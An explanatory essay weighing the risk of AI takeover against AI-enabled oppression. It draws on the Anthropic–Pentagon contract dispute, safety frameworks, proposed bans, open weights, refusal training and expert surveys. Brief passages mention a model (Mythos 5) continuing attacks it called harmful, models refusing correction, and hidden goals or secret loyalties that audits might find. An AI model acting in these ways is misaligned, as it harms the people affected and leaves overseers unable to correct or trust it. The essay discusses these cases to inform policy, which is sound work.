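Gradual disempowerment can end in an AI takeover, oppression, or neither. If AI systems gain lasting control against people's will, that is an AI takeover, even without a sudden seizure of power. If a small elite keeps control and suppresses everyone else, it is oppression. It is neither if people live comfortably on benefits and are free to protest, but their government has no reason to listen. Carvalho's worst case is oppression that comes close to extinction, with the elite eventually eliminating the rest of humanity and living on with its robots.

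## Do measures against one risk help or worsen the other?

Because the two risks share some causes, a measure aimed at one often affects the other, and may make it worse. An agency with enough power to stop a company from building superintelligence might also be able to force the company to help with surveillance. A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, shows some of these effects.

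### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic agreed in 2024 to supply its Claude models for classified work. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, says on the podcast EconTalk (2026) that the Biden administration accepted a contract that ruled out domestic mass surveillance and weapons that find and kill targets without human involvement. In 2025, he says, the Trump administration expanded the deal to as much as $200 million and kept both limits.

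That autumn, the department told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes Anthropic's response. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run lethal weapons, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, it argued that AI made things possible that existing law did not address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

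The department maintained that mass surveillance was already illegal, but officials and the public may mean different things by the term. Dean Ball gives the example of a weather app that tracks its users' locations and sells the data. An agency can buy it, combine it with web-browsing records and satellite images, and learn a great deal about individuals. In many areas of national security law, none of this counts as surveillance, and until AI, the main limit on it was analysts' time.

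A customer could have started such a programme without any advance in AI, using a model Anthropic was already selling and data from a broker. The dispute doesn't show that the department planned one.

At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. He was thus threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation.

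### What OpenAI agreed to

Hegseth had alternatives, and OpenAI soon agreed to supply models for classified use. Barak, who works at OpenAI, describes the terms on the blog Windows on Theory. The contract prohibits using the models to direct lethal autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance, including the analysis of commercially available data about people in the United States. It does not currently cover the NSA or the department's other intelligence agencies. OpenAI can also build its own safeguards and place engineers with the department.

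Dean Ball considers these terms weaker than the ones Anthropic wanted. He thinks OpenAI is relying mainly on technology, with a system that would recognize and refuse requests that amounted to domestic mass surveillance. Barak also puts more weight on the safeguards than on the contract's wording.

Technical limits are worth having as well as written ones. Anthropic's limits on the department were purely contractual, so the company could not see how officials used Claude or block a forbidden use. The version of Claude for national security users gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores.

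But a technical safeguard works only if the customer tolerates refusals. The Intercept sued for the Pentagon's AI contracts, and *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages covering Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Intercept also reported that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for AI designed to rarely say no.

### Two courts disagree

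The government had used two different laws against Anthropic, so the company challenged it in two courts. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The government had set out its whole rationale in a four-page memo, which relied largely on the claim that Anthropic had a back door into Claude after delivery. Government lawyers later backed away from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier, but she objected to the much broader penalties, which included a ban on defence contractors doing any business with Anthropic.

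A week later, a Pentagon official insisted that Anthropic was still designated a supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). The department was also close to moving all its classified AI work to other suppliers, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

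On 25 September the second court, the D.C. Circuit, ruled for the government by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The relevant 2018 law defines a supply-chain risk to include the danger that someone will sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product to disrupt its use. The majority pointed out that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. A disagreement over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation had also left the department unsure that Claude would work when needed. The majority found that the department had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its opinions.

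Lin drew a different lesson from a 2025 case in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that anyone there suspected malice.

Supporters of the Pentagon say that uncertainty itself is the danger. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argues that Lin gave too little weight to what happens when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Dean Ball replies that "all lawful uses" is an odd demand, since a missile contract contains no such term. He adds that, in practice, the administration decides what is lawful until a court stops it.

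On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In mid-November the case was still open and the designation still stood.

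### What safety frameworks measure

Leading AI companies publish safety frameworks, which are promises about what they will do as their models become more capable. A company chooses a dangerous ability, sets a threshold for it and tests each new model. A typical threshold is whether a model could seriously help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. If a model might reach the threshold, the company must add safeguards, such as filters that block certain requests and better protection against theft of the model.

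In early 2026, Anthropic's framework covered chemical and biological weapons and AI that automates AI research. OpenAI's covered biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind's had similar categories and also covered harmful manipulation, meaning AI that could change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. This was the closest any of the three came to covering oppression. None had a threshold for mass surveillance or for helping someone seize power. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025.

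On Windows on Theory, Barak proposes that companies track the use of AI to collect, analyse or de-anonymise people's data on a mass scale, just as they track biological and cyber risks. He would also include high-stakes automated decisions, such as choosing whom to prosecute for political reasons. Much of this work is classified, so companies couldn't report everything, but he thinks they could at least be open about their process. He argues that AI researchers are good at improving what they can measure, but he is less confident that they have enough time.

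The proposal's one clear advantage is that, as Barak points out, a safeguard against mass surveillance doesn't have to be perfect, because the surveillance takes so many requests. Suppose a filter catches only one bad request in a hundred. Someone who needs ten answers to make a poison would have about a 90% chance of never triggering it, but an agency that sends a million requests to profile citizens would trigger it about 10,000 times. However, those alarms help only if someone willing to object sees them, and Anthropic could not see the scores that Claude's monitor produced.

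Capability tests are poorly suited to limiting surveillance, because models have been capable enough for it for some time. Lermen and colleagues' agent could already unmask most of the forum users they tested, using skills that also help people summarise documents and search the web. A threshold low enough to catch this ability would cover nearly every useful model, while a higher one would miss models that can already do this.

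Companies test their most capable new models most closely, but a ruler who wants to read every message needs the cheapest model that can do the job. A small model released next year might score well below today's best on every capability test and still make mass surveillance affordable for a poor government, so the tests would give no warning of this risk.

Testing a model also cannot show who will use it. An AI needs the same skills to audit people chosen at random as to audit donors to the opposition. A company that adopted Barak's proposal would therefore have to track different quantities, such as the cost of building a profile of one person, how many people each customer profiles, and how often its models refuse bulk requests. It could measure the first in a laboratory, but to measure the other two it would have to monitor its customers, including governments that may not allow monitoring.

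### Banning superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, would go much further than the companies' frameworks. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. The bill, which has not become law, would also pause advanced AI development and set up a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

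An effective ban would reduce the risk of takeover more directly than any other measure here. If only one country banned development, developers elsewhere could continue, so MIRI wants a worldwide halt. An effective ban would also prevent some of the worst forms of oppression, including coups by a few people with exclusive access to superhuman AI. But it would do little about face recognition, message screening or automated tax audits, because governments already have models that can do this work.

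Enforcing a ban on superintelligence takes monitoring, but at first governments probably wouldn't have to spy on everyone. Training a leading model takes an enormous number of specialised chips in a few very large data centres. Inspectors could count the chips and check what the biggest clusters were doing without reading anybody's messages.

A ban on dangerous training runs gets harder to enforce as training methods improve. Suppose such a run needs 100,000 chips today, and better methods cut that by two-thirds every year. After four years it would need about 1,200 chips, and after eight years about 15. Inspectors would then have to watch universities and small firms. Governments could instead restrict research into better methods, but that would mean controlling what scientists publish and perhaps what they tell one another. A short pause could therefore be much less intrusive than a permanent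 ban, unless governments could keep the number of chips required from falling.

### One project or many?

Another way to slow a race between companies is to replace them with a single project run by the state. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that he found it "an insane proposition" that the US government would let a startup develop superintelligence. A single project would have no domestic competitors, so it could spend longer on safety, and the government could guard one set of models more easily than five. But it would still face rivals abroad, and a mistake in its model could spread to everything built on it.

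Centralising AI development has a clearer effect on the risk of oppression, which it increases. Forethought considers an AI-enabled coup significantly more likely if only one project is developing the most advanced AI. It recommends that governments avoid centralising development unless reducing other risks requires it, and that they protect any central project against coups. Its rules for governments include buying military AI from several suppliers and never letting one person direct enough of it to stage a coup.

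In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, Patel agrees that it is crazy to trust private companies with superintelligence, but sees no reason to think the White House or the Pentagon would do better. He also rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons that people often use to justify a state takeover. A bomb does one thing, while AI is more like industrialisation, which also produced terrible weapons. Free societies banned or regulated those weapons without giving governments control of every factory. Patel adds that if one AI company refuses to sell, the government can go to its competitors, though he accepts that this argument would weaken if only one company could build the most powerful systems.

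Competition among AI suppliers makes it harder for any one company to control an army through its software. But it also lets a government reject suppliers that set limits until it finds one that doesn't, as the Anthropic dispute shows.

### Releasing the weights

Open-weight release takes this further, because no supplier can then refuse to provide the model. It can increase takeover risk, because if a model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can't switch off the copies, and users can remove its safeguards. But outside researchers can examine the model closely, which may help them find hidden goals that a company had missed or concealed.

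Open weights can both help and hinder oppression. They let a government use AI without depending on suppliers that might refuse it, but they give activists AI that the government can't cut off. They also make it harder for a small group to keep powerful AI to itself. Forethought's recommendation is narrower. It says companies should share access with several independent parties, which doesn't require publishing the weights.

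Timing may ease this trade-off. If open models catch up with the best closed ones as quickly as Patel expects, a rule that kept only the newest models closed would delay a ruler's access to comparable models by about a year. The rule would do more against takeover, because the newest and most capable models are the main concern there. Activists would also be limited to older models, but those can already translate documents and search public records. The delay helps only if developers use it to find out whether a model is safe before others can copy it.

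### Models that refuse

Developers can also train their models to refuse illegitimate orders. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model not to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the military or the economy, even if Anthropic asks it to. The constitution compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. Anthropic wants Claude to consider whether people are gaining power by a fair process, whether courts or voters can hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly.

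These questions would help an agent recognise an obvious coup, but they help much less when it receives one tax file and can't see the political purpose behind it. In addition, the constitution applies to Anthropic's general-access models, and some specialised models don't fully follow it.

Writing rules for a model doesn't guarantee that it will follow them either. Mythos 5 carried on with attacks even though it called them harmful when asked. Similarly, a model might condemn political persecution in a conversation and then spend three days compiling files on a ruler's critics. Forethought therefore wants several independent groups to test whether models keep to their rules under pressure.

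Refusal could make an AI takeover easier if a model with poor judgement also refused correction. But some refusals reduce both risks. Forethought recommends that AI systems working on AI research refuse to give their successors secret loyalties, and that developers audit models, training data and code for signs of them. An auditor would use many of the same methods to find a model that secretly serves its company's chief executive as to find one that secretly pursues its own goals. Such audits are probably the measure against coups that would also help most against takeover.

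The September ruling gives companies that want government contracts a reason to sell models that refuse less. The D.C. Circuit counted the restrictions Anthropic had trained into Claude as support for the finding that Claude was a security risk. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade association that backed Anthropic in court, warns that the decision leaves contractors unsure what else might count. If the ruling stands, refusal, the safeguard that Barak and Forethought both rely on, will be hardest to keep in the army and the security services, where it would matter most.

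### Limiting what governments do with data

Laws can also restrict how AI is used, whatever model a government has. Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has banned several uses linked to oppression. Authorities can't use AI to score people on their social behaviour if this leads to unjustified treatment, to predict from a personality profile alone that someone will commit a crime, or to infer political opinions from biometric data. Nobody may use it to build a face-recognition database by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or security cameras. Police can use live facial recognition in public only for listed purposes, such as finding a missing person, preventing a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in a serious crime.

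These rules suit the danger better than capability thresholds, because they apply equally to an old, cheap model and a new one. But they have large gaps. The Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and security services are often the ones that watch a government's opponents. Police can also search recorded footage under looser rules than those for live recognition, which could be enough to identify people who attended a march.

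American law has a different gap. Agencies have been able to buy location data that police would generally need a warrant to get from a phone company. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 to stop such purchases, but the Senate didn't. A ban would address the problem Dean Ball describes without requiring anyone to define mass surveillance or decide how capable an AI model is.

Limits like these would barely affect the chance that someone builds a misaligned superintelligence, but they might reduce the damage a weaker system could do. If the law keeps tax, health and police records apart and requires an official to approve each penalty, an AI that breaks into one agency can't easily use the others. The main weakness is that the rulers most likely to abuse data are also the most likely to ignore or repeal the law.

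### Does safety law give rulers a weapon?

Patel's most serious objection to AI safety laws is that a would-be despot could use them. He thinks their central terms are so vague that a government could interpret them however it liked. Officials might call a model "manipulative" for telling users that the administration's tariffs are a mistake, or a threat to national security for refusing to help with surveillance. Safety researchers invented the category "autonomy risk" to prevent an AI takeover, but officials might even use it to ban models that disobey because they have their own sense of right and wrong.

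Patel considers Anthropic naive for asking for more regulation. Its safety roadmap suggests that the most advanced AI may eventually need oversight closer to that of nuclear energy or finance. In the Pentagon dispute, officials had to stretch laws written for other purposes, and he asks why anyone would give them a law designed to control AI.

Patel concedes the strong reply that only a rule binding every company can stop competitors from undercutting those that spend time and money on safety, and he accepts that some regulation is inevitable. But he admits that he doesn't know how to design regulation that a ruler couldn't exploit. He would rather ban specific harmful uses, such as cyberattacks, and pass laws against government abuses such as AI-powered mass surveillance.

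The dispute supports part of his objection. The appeals court majority read a sabotage law broadly enough to cover a supplier that openly refused a contract term, so vague wording did help the government. But the government did this without any AI safety law, so refusing to pass one wouldn't have protected Anthropic. Narrow definitions, proportionate penalties and quick access to independent courts would help more. Lin's ruling shows that a court can examine and reject a national security claim, although the department kept its other designation in force.

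Patel's alternative, a ban on harmful uses, also does little to reduce the takeover risk. Such a ban works when a person misuses AI and the police can punish them afterwards. It can't deter a misaligned system, and if that system takes control, the police may no longer be able to enforce the ban. Preventing a takeover requires rules about what companies build and how they test it, and these are the rules Patel fears most. The table compares the likely effects of each measure.

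| Measure | Effect on the risk of AI takeover | Effect on the risk of oppression |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds in safety frameworks | Helps, unless models behave differently in tests | Very little, because cheap existing models are good enough |
| Company limits in government contracts | Very little | Helps until the government finds another supplier |
| Ban or pause on superintelligence | Helps most, if it applies worldwide | Prevents the most advanced forms but not current ones; long enforcement could become intrusive |
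| Single state-run project | Uncertain: less competition at home, but one model could fail everywhere | Worsens it by concentrating control |
| Open-weight release | Probably worsens it, because nobody can recall a dangerous model | Mixed: frees both rulers and activists from suppliers |
| Training models to refuse illegitimate orders | Mixed: could make a badly aligned model harder to correct | Helps, if models notice the abuse and governments accept refusals |
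| Audits for secret loyalties and hidden goals | Helps | Helps against coups, but not against open abuse by officials |
| Limits on government use and purchase of data | Very little, but may limit the damage | Helps where courts can enforce them |

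## Which risk has the stronger claim to priority?

A foundation with money for one programme, or a legislature with time for one bill, may have to choose between the two risks. The choice should depend on how likely each harm is, how bad it would be, and whether people could undo it. It should also depend on how soon the harm could arrive, how much anyone can do about it, and how many people are already working on it.

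### Does needing weaker AI make lasting oppression likelier?

Edson Reistad argues on the Effective Altruism Forum that the tools for stable totalitarianism should arrive sooner than a misaligned AI capable of wiping out humanity, and are at least as likely to arrive at all. A ruler would need surveillance of everyone, weapons that kill without a human operator, and AI that helps the security services. All of these require weaker AI than wiping out humanity would, and AI reaches lower levels of ability before higher ones.

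This is a good argument about the tools, but a ruler must also seek permanent rule, defeat everyone who resists, and then stay in control. Almost every army has enough soldiers to overthrow its government, but most never try, and many that try fail. An AI takeover also has further steps, since a capable system must have the wrong goals and get past human defences.

The table shows how much these later steps matter. Every input is invented and applies only if the earlier steps in its chain have happened.

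| Invented input | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| AI becomes good enough for lasting oppression | 90% | 90% |
| A ruler tries to make their rule permanent | 30% | 40% |
| The ruler succeeds and the regime lasts | 5% | 20% |
| **Chance of lasting oppression** | **1.4%** | **7.2%** |
| AI becomes capable enough to take over | 60% | 40% |
| A misaligned system takes over | 10% | 5% |
| **Chance of AI takeover** | **6%** | **2%** |

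In both cases, AI is more likely to become capable enough for oppression than for a takeover, as Reistad argues. But takeover is more than four times as likely as lasting oppression in Case A, and less than a third as likely in Case B.

The order reverses in Case B mostly because the ruler's chance of lasting success is four times higher. The next biggest reason is that the chance of a capable system taking over is half as high. The first row, which Reistad's argument supports, is the same in both cases and could make little difference anyway. Raising it to 100% in Case A would increase the chance of lasting oppression only to 1.5%. For oppression to be as likely as takeover in Case A, the ruler's chance of lasting success would have to rise from 5% to about 22%.

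Reistad's argument is stronger if the tools for oppression arrive long before AI that could take over, because rulers would then have more time to use them. Suppose they arrive 15 years earlier, with a 0.2% chance each year that some regime makes itself permanent. Those years alone would add about three percentage points to the risk, twice the total in Case A. Many rulers might also try, since about half of the world's countries are autocracies. But this assumes that a regime could make itself permanent with the weaker AI.

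### What probabilities have people given?

80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* makes a similar calculation for roughly the next century. It gives a 25% chance that technology makes permanent rule possible, a 25% chance that someone then tries to establish it, and a 5% chance that they succeed. The product is about 0.3%, or one in 330. The first figure is far below the 90% in the table because it refers to technology that could keep a regime in power indefinitely, and surveillance alone may not do that. 80,000 Hours is very unsure of all three numbers.

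Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, gave a much higher figure in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand, as he recalled on Econlib (2008). Spread evenly, that is about 0.5% per century, which is closer to 80,000 Hours' estimate. But the risk may not be spread evenly if advanced AI makes this century unusually dangerous.

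Estimates for AI takeover vary far more. MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% without drastic action, while forecasters in one large tournament put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3% (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*). Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, usually give less than 1%. Most of these figures are higher than 0.3%, which favours putting takeover first. But they come from different people using different methods, and nobody can check them against past cases.

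### Could a tyranny last for ever?

The Nazis ruled Germany for 12 years and the Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for less than four. Caplan asked on Econlib (2005) whether totalitarian regimes have been short-lived by nature or by accident. If they are short-lived by nature, they are terrible for the people who live under them but do not threaten humanity's long-term future. If they were short-lived by accident, a later regime could learn from their mistakes.

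He considers succession their greatest weakness. Political killing in the Soviet Union fell sharply after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let people in China return to fairly normal lives after Mao. To last, a regime needs new leaders who believe in it as firmly as the old ones did. But it also has to let some of its future leaders learn from freer countries to keep up with them. A young official who goes abroad to study engineering will also see how people live there, and may come home with doubts.

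A world government would not face this dilemma, because it would have no rivals. In Caplan's chapter, his estimate falls from 5% to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not decrease over the next thousand years, and rises to 25% if it decreases to one. He therefore worries that exaggerated fears of doomsday could lead people to accept a world government that later turns totalitarian. MIRI's proposal for a worldwide halt to superintelligence is open to this objection, although inspectors who count chips would have much less power than a government that ran everything.

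Economic failure also helped to bring down the Soviet Union, but it doesn't always end a regime. North Korea's regime survived a famine that killed hundreds of thousands of people, and power has passed from father to son twice. Caplan pointed out on Econlib that communist governments gave people poor incentives to make consumer goods but good incentives in the areas those governments cared about, such as the army, the secret police and the border guards. A poor dictatorship can therefore still be good at repression. Poverty is probably more dangerous to it when richer rivals can outspend it on the military.

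Advanced AI might solve the succession problem by making successors unnecessary. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman set out the case in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the mental work people can. A ruler's beliefs die with the ruler, but a computer can copy an AI system's goals exactly and correct any errors. Copies in many places could check one another, so damage to one wouldn't change what the others did. If these systems also controlled the police and the army, the regime would no longer need people who believed in it. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could feasibly pursue the same goals for millions, perhaps trillions, of years, though they don't argue that this is likely.

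Their case undermines Reistad's, because making a tyranny permanent would take much more advanced AI than making one efficient. That AI would also have to be almost perfectly aligned, since nobody would have the power to correct it after the ruler died. A dictator who left the state to a badly aligned system would cause an AI takeover. A regime with only the AI of 2026 might be cruel and long-lasting, but it would still have to find heirs and keep up with its rivals.

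Defenders of Reistad's argument could answer that a regime doesn't have to solve every problem at once. If today's AI keeps a dictatorship in power for another 20 years, the dictatorship may still be there when AI that could make it permanent arrives. Weaker AI would then matter because it determined who was in charge at that moment.

Holden Karnofsky has long argued that advanced AI could lead to societies that stay the same for billions of years. But in the Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”*, he calls this one of the weakest parts of his case and describes his own treatment as "pretty hand-wavy". He was relying partly on informal notes by Riedel, and the longer analysis by Riedel, Finnveden and Shulman had not yet appeared.

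Another doubt is whether any government could get far enough ahead to rule the world. A critical reply to *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that dozens of serious competitors in rival countries are developing AI. Military superiority also doesn't guarantee political control, as the United States found in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. Those wars are an imperfect guide because American forces relied on local officials and soldiers, whom a ruler with enough automated police would need less. The point about competitors is harder to answer unless one developer's AI improves much faster than everyone else's.

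A regime might also make its rule permanent in a single large country without conquering the rest of the world. 80,000 Hours thinks this may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future. Hundreds of millions of people could lose any hope of freedom while the rest of humanity carried on. But the regime would still have free neighbours, so it would face Caplan's dilemma.

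Extinction is certain to be permanent, which is the best reason to rank takeover first on this criterion. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* argues that institutions enforced by AGI, or worldwide power concentrated in a few hands, could also have extremely long-lasting effects, contrary to some people's view that only extinction's effects would reliably last. The argument is a good reason not to dismiss lasting oppression, but it depends on AI well beyond what police use now.

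### How should decades of oppression weigh against extinction?

Most oppression will probably end, as it always has. To compare it with extinction, suppose cheaper surveillance puts 500 million more people under severe oppression for 40 years, and each of those years is worth a fifth less to them than a year of freedom. The loss would equal 4 billion years of life. If extinction killed 8 billion people who would each have lived another 40 years, the loss would be 320 billion years, or 80 times as much.

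On these invented figures, an 80% chance of the oppression is as bad as a 1% chance of the extinction, since each has an expected loss of 3.2 billion years. Someone who thinks widespread oppression is nearly certain and extinction very unlikely could reasonably put oppression first, even if every dictatorship eventually falls.

Counting people who haven't been born greatly changes the comparison. If 8 billion people would otherwise be alive at any time over the next 10,000 years, extinction would mean the loss of 80 trillion years of life. A 1% chance of that is an expected loss of 800 billion years, 250 times the expected loss from the oppression. Philosophers disagree about whether to count these lives. Some argue that nobody is harmed by never being born, while others think the loss of humanity's whole future would be the worst thing about extinction.

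The example may also make oppression look too mild, because totalitarian governments kill people as well as frighten them. According to 80,000 Hours, such regimes killed tens of millions of people in the twentieth century, perhaps more than 100 million. If 100 million people each lost 40 years of life, those deaths alone would add another 4 billion lost years. 80,000 Hours also says that a tyranny that never ended could be as bad as extinction or worse, because people would go on suffering with almost no hope of change.

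Some people reject this sort of arithmetic altogether. They might say that a government has a duty not to persecute its citizens, and that no calculation about future generations can excuse breaking it. That duty gives governments a strong reason to stop oppressing people, but it is less useful to a charity that causes neither harm and is deciding which one to work against.

### Which danger can people do more about?

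Oppression is the more urgent risk if the main concern is people who are suffering now. Police already use AI to find protesters, and a surveillance network is harder to remove once officials depend on it. The case for working on AI takeover now is that people must learn to make advanced AI safe before it is able to take over. If AI that could take over is five years away and making it safe takes ten, waiting for clearer evidence would be a disaster. The same deadline applies to preventing permanent oppression if that oppression requires equally advanced AI.

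Researchers have some practical advantages in preventing an AI takeover. They can run the same model through a dangerous situation hundreds of times, changing one detail to see its effect, which nobody can do with a dictatorship. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so a small number of decisions could make a large difference. The main doubt is whether methods that work on today's AI will still work on systems that can deceive their testers.

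People who oppose oppression have a longer record to learn from. Courts, elections, warrants and a free press have restrained governments before, and using them again requires no scientific breakthrough. But they work worst in the countries that most need them. 80,000 Hours notes that totalitarian states have usually fallen through war, resistance or failed succession, which few individuals can influence. It suggests acting earlier, for example by protecting democratic institutions or developing technology that defends people's privacy. Even this can go wrong, since encryption protects criminals as well as dissidents.

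It is hard to say which risk is more neglected, because the answer depends on what counts as work against oppression. 80,000 Hours doesn't know of anyone who works solely on preventing stable totalitarianism, and puts spending on somewhat related work, such as defending democratic institutions, at $10 million to $100 million a year. A broader count would include the almost $1.2 trillion that NATO countries spent on their armed forces in 2023, partly to deter dictatorships. It would also include the work of journalists, opposition parties and human rights groups, who resist oppression without thinking of it as work on AI.

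AI companies have commercial reasons to fund some alignment research, because customers want products that do what they ask. They have less reason to build products that governments can't abuse, since governments are also customers. This suggests that outside money might do more good fighting oppression. However, companies also have little reason to delay a product to study dangers that would appear only in much more capable systems, so parts of the takeover problem may be just as neglected.

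80,000 Hours ranks stable totalitarianism somewhat below its most pressing problems, mainly because it thinks the outcome is unlikely. That judgement doesn't cover all oppression, since a dictatorship that fell after 50 years would not count as stable totalitarianism, however many people it had harmed.

### What do experts fear most?

Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts rated 24 risks for the following five years, and each gave probabilities only for risks within their expertise. A "catastrophic" outcome meant, for example, more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, or damage to civilisation such as authoritarian lock-in.

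| Risk | Chance of catastrophe if current practices continue | With practical, cost-effective safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% |

The experts gave power centralisation and misalignment nearly the same chance of causing a catastrophe. With safeguards, their estimates fell by almost half for misalignment and by about two-fifths for power centralisation. So misalignment may be slightly easier to reduce, but the gap is small compared with the uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for power centralisation alone runs from 12% to 25%.

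The categories don't match the two risks well. "Power centralisation" includes unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so an expert worried about billionaires and an expert worried about secret police could both have rated it highly. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm by malicious people as well as by misaligned systems. A failure that cost $100 billion would count as catastrophic even if it fell far short of a takeover. A five-year horizon also excludes much of what MIRI and Caplan fear.

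Saeri and colleagues also asked every expert which three risks worried them most over the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities (21.6%).

Another survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), asked AI experts for the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. One respondent wrote that the pressing danger was corporations using AI unethically, not an evil AI destroying humanity. Another wrote that the biggest misconception was that catastrophe is impossible. These answers show that AI experts disagree, but not how many hold each view.

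### What does the public fear most?

People often worry more about surveillance than about extinction when a survey asks about both. YouGov found that 76% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about technology's effect on government surveillance, while 41% were that concerned about a technology causing "the end of the human race on Earth". The questions were about technology in general, so some respondents may have been thinking of nuclear weapons or phone tapping.

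In *What's scaring people about AI?*, Travis M. describes a study of concerns about AI by the research group Clearer Thinking. Authoritarian control ranked among the top three of 16 concerns, along with misinformation and scams. Clearer Thinking's example was using AI to monitor people and punish them for their behavior, which is close to what this debate means by oppression.

In other surveys, people emphasized different fears. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking* reports on an Anthropic survey that YouGov carried out online in November and December 2025. Among 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, job loss was the most common fear. According to GZERO Media (2026), a poll by the research firm Public First in several countries found that job loss, losing control of advanced AI and misuse by bad actors were among the most common worries.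 Many people described scenarios in which AI "takes control".

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* reports a rise in concern about AI among US adults in June 2026, but its question about AI in daily life doesn't distinguish worry about oppression from worry about takeover.

These surveys are useful to politicians who want to know what voters will support, but they can't settle which risk is greater. A person can be very concerned about surveillance because it already affects them and still think extinction would be far worse.

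### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics think that prioritizing superintelligence is itself harmful, because public concern is limited and worry about extinction leaves less for harms that are already happening. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's risks.

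The headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently make people less concerned about immediate harms. In all groups, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than an existential catastrophe.

One exception came from the second experiment, where people who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the large number of tests, and the effect did not appear in the larger third experiment.

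The immediate harms in these experiments included bias, misinformation and job losses, but not surveillance or political repression. Extinction could compete for attention more directly with oppression than with those harms, since extinction and oppression are both frightening stories about losing control. The experiments also measured reactions to only a few headlines, and years of news coverage may have different effects.

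The distraction that critics fear could also happen inside institutions without changing public opinion. A minister might care about surveillance as much as ever but assign the only available expert team to work on superintelligence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Hoes and Gilardi's findings leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Researchers would have to track budgets and staff over several years to find out.

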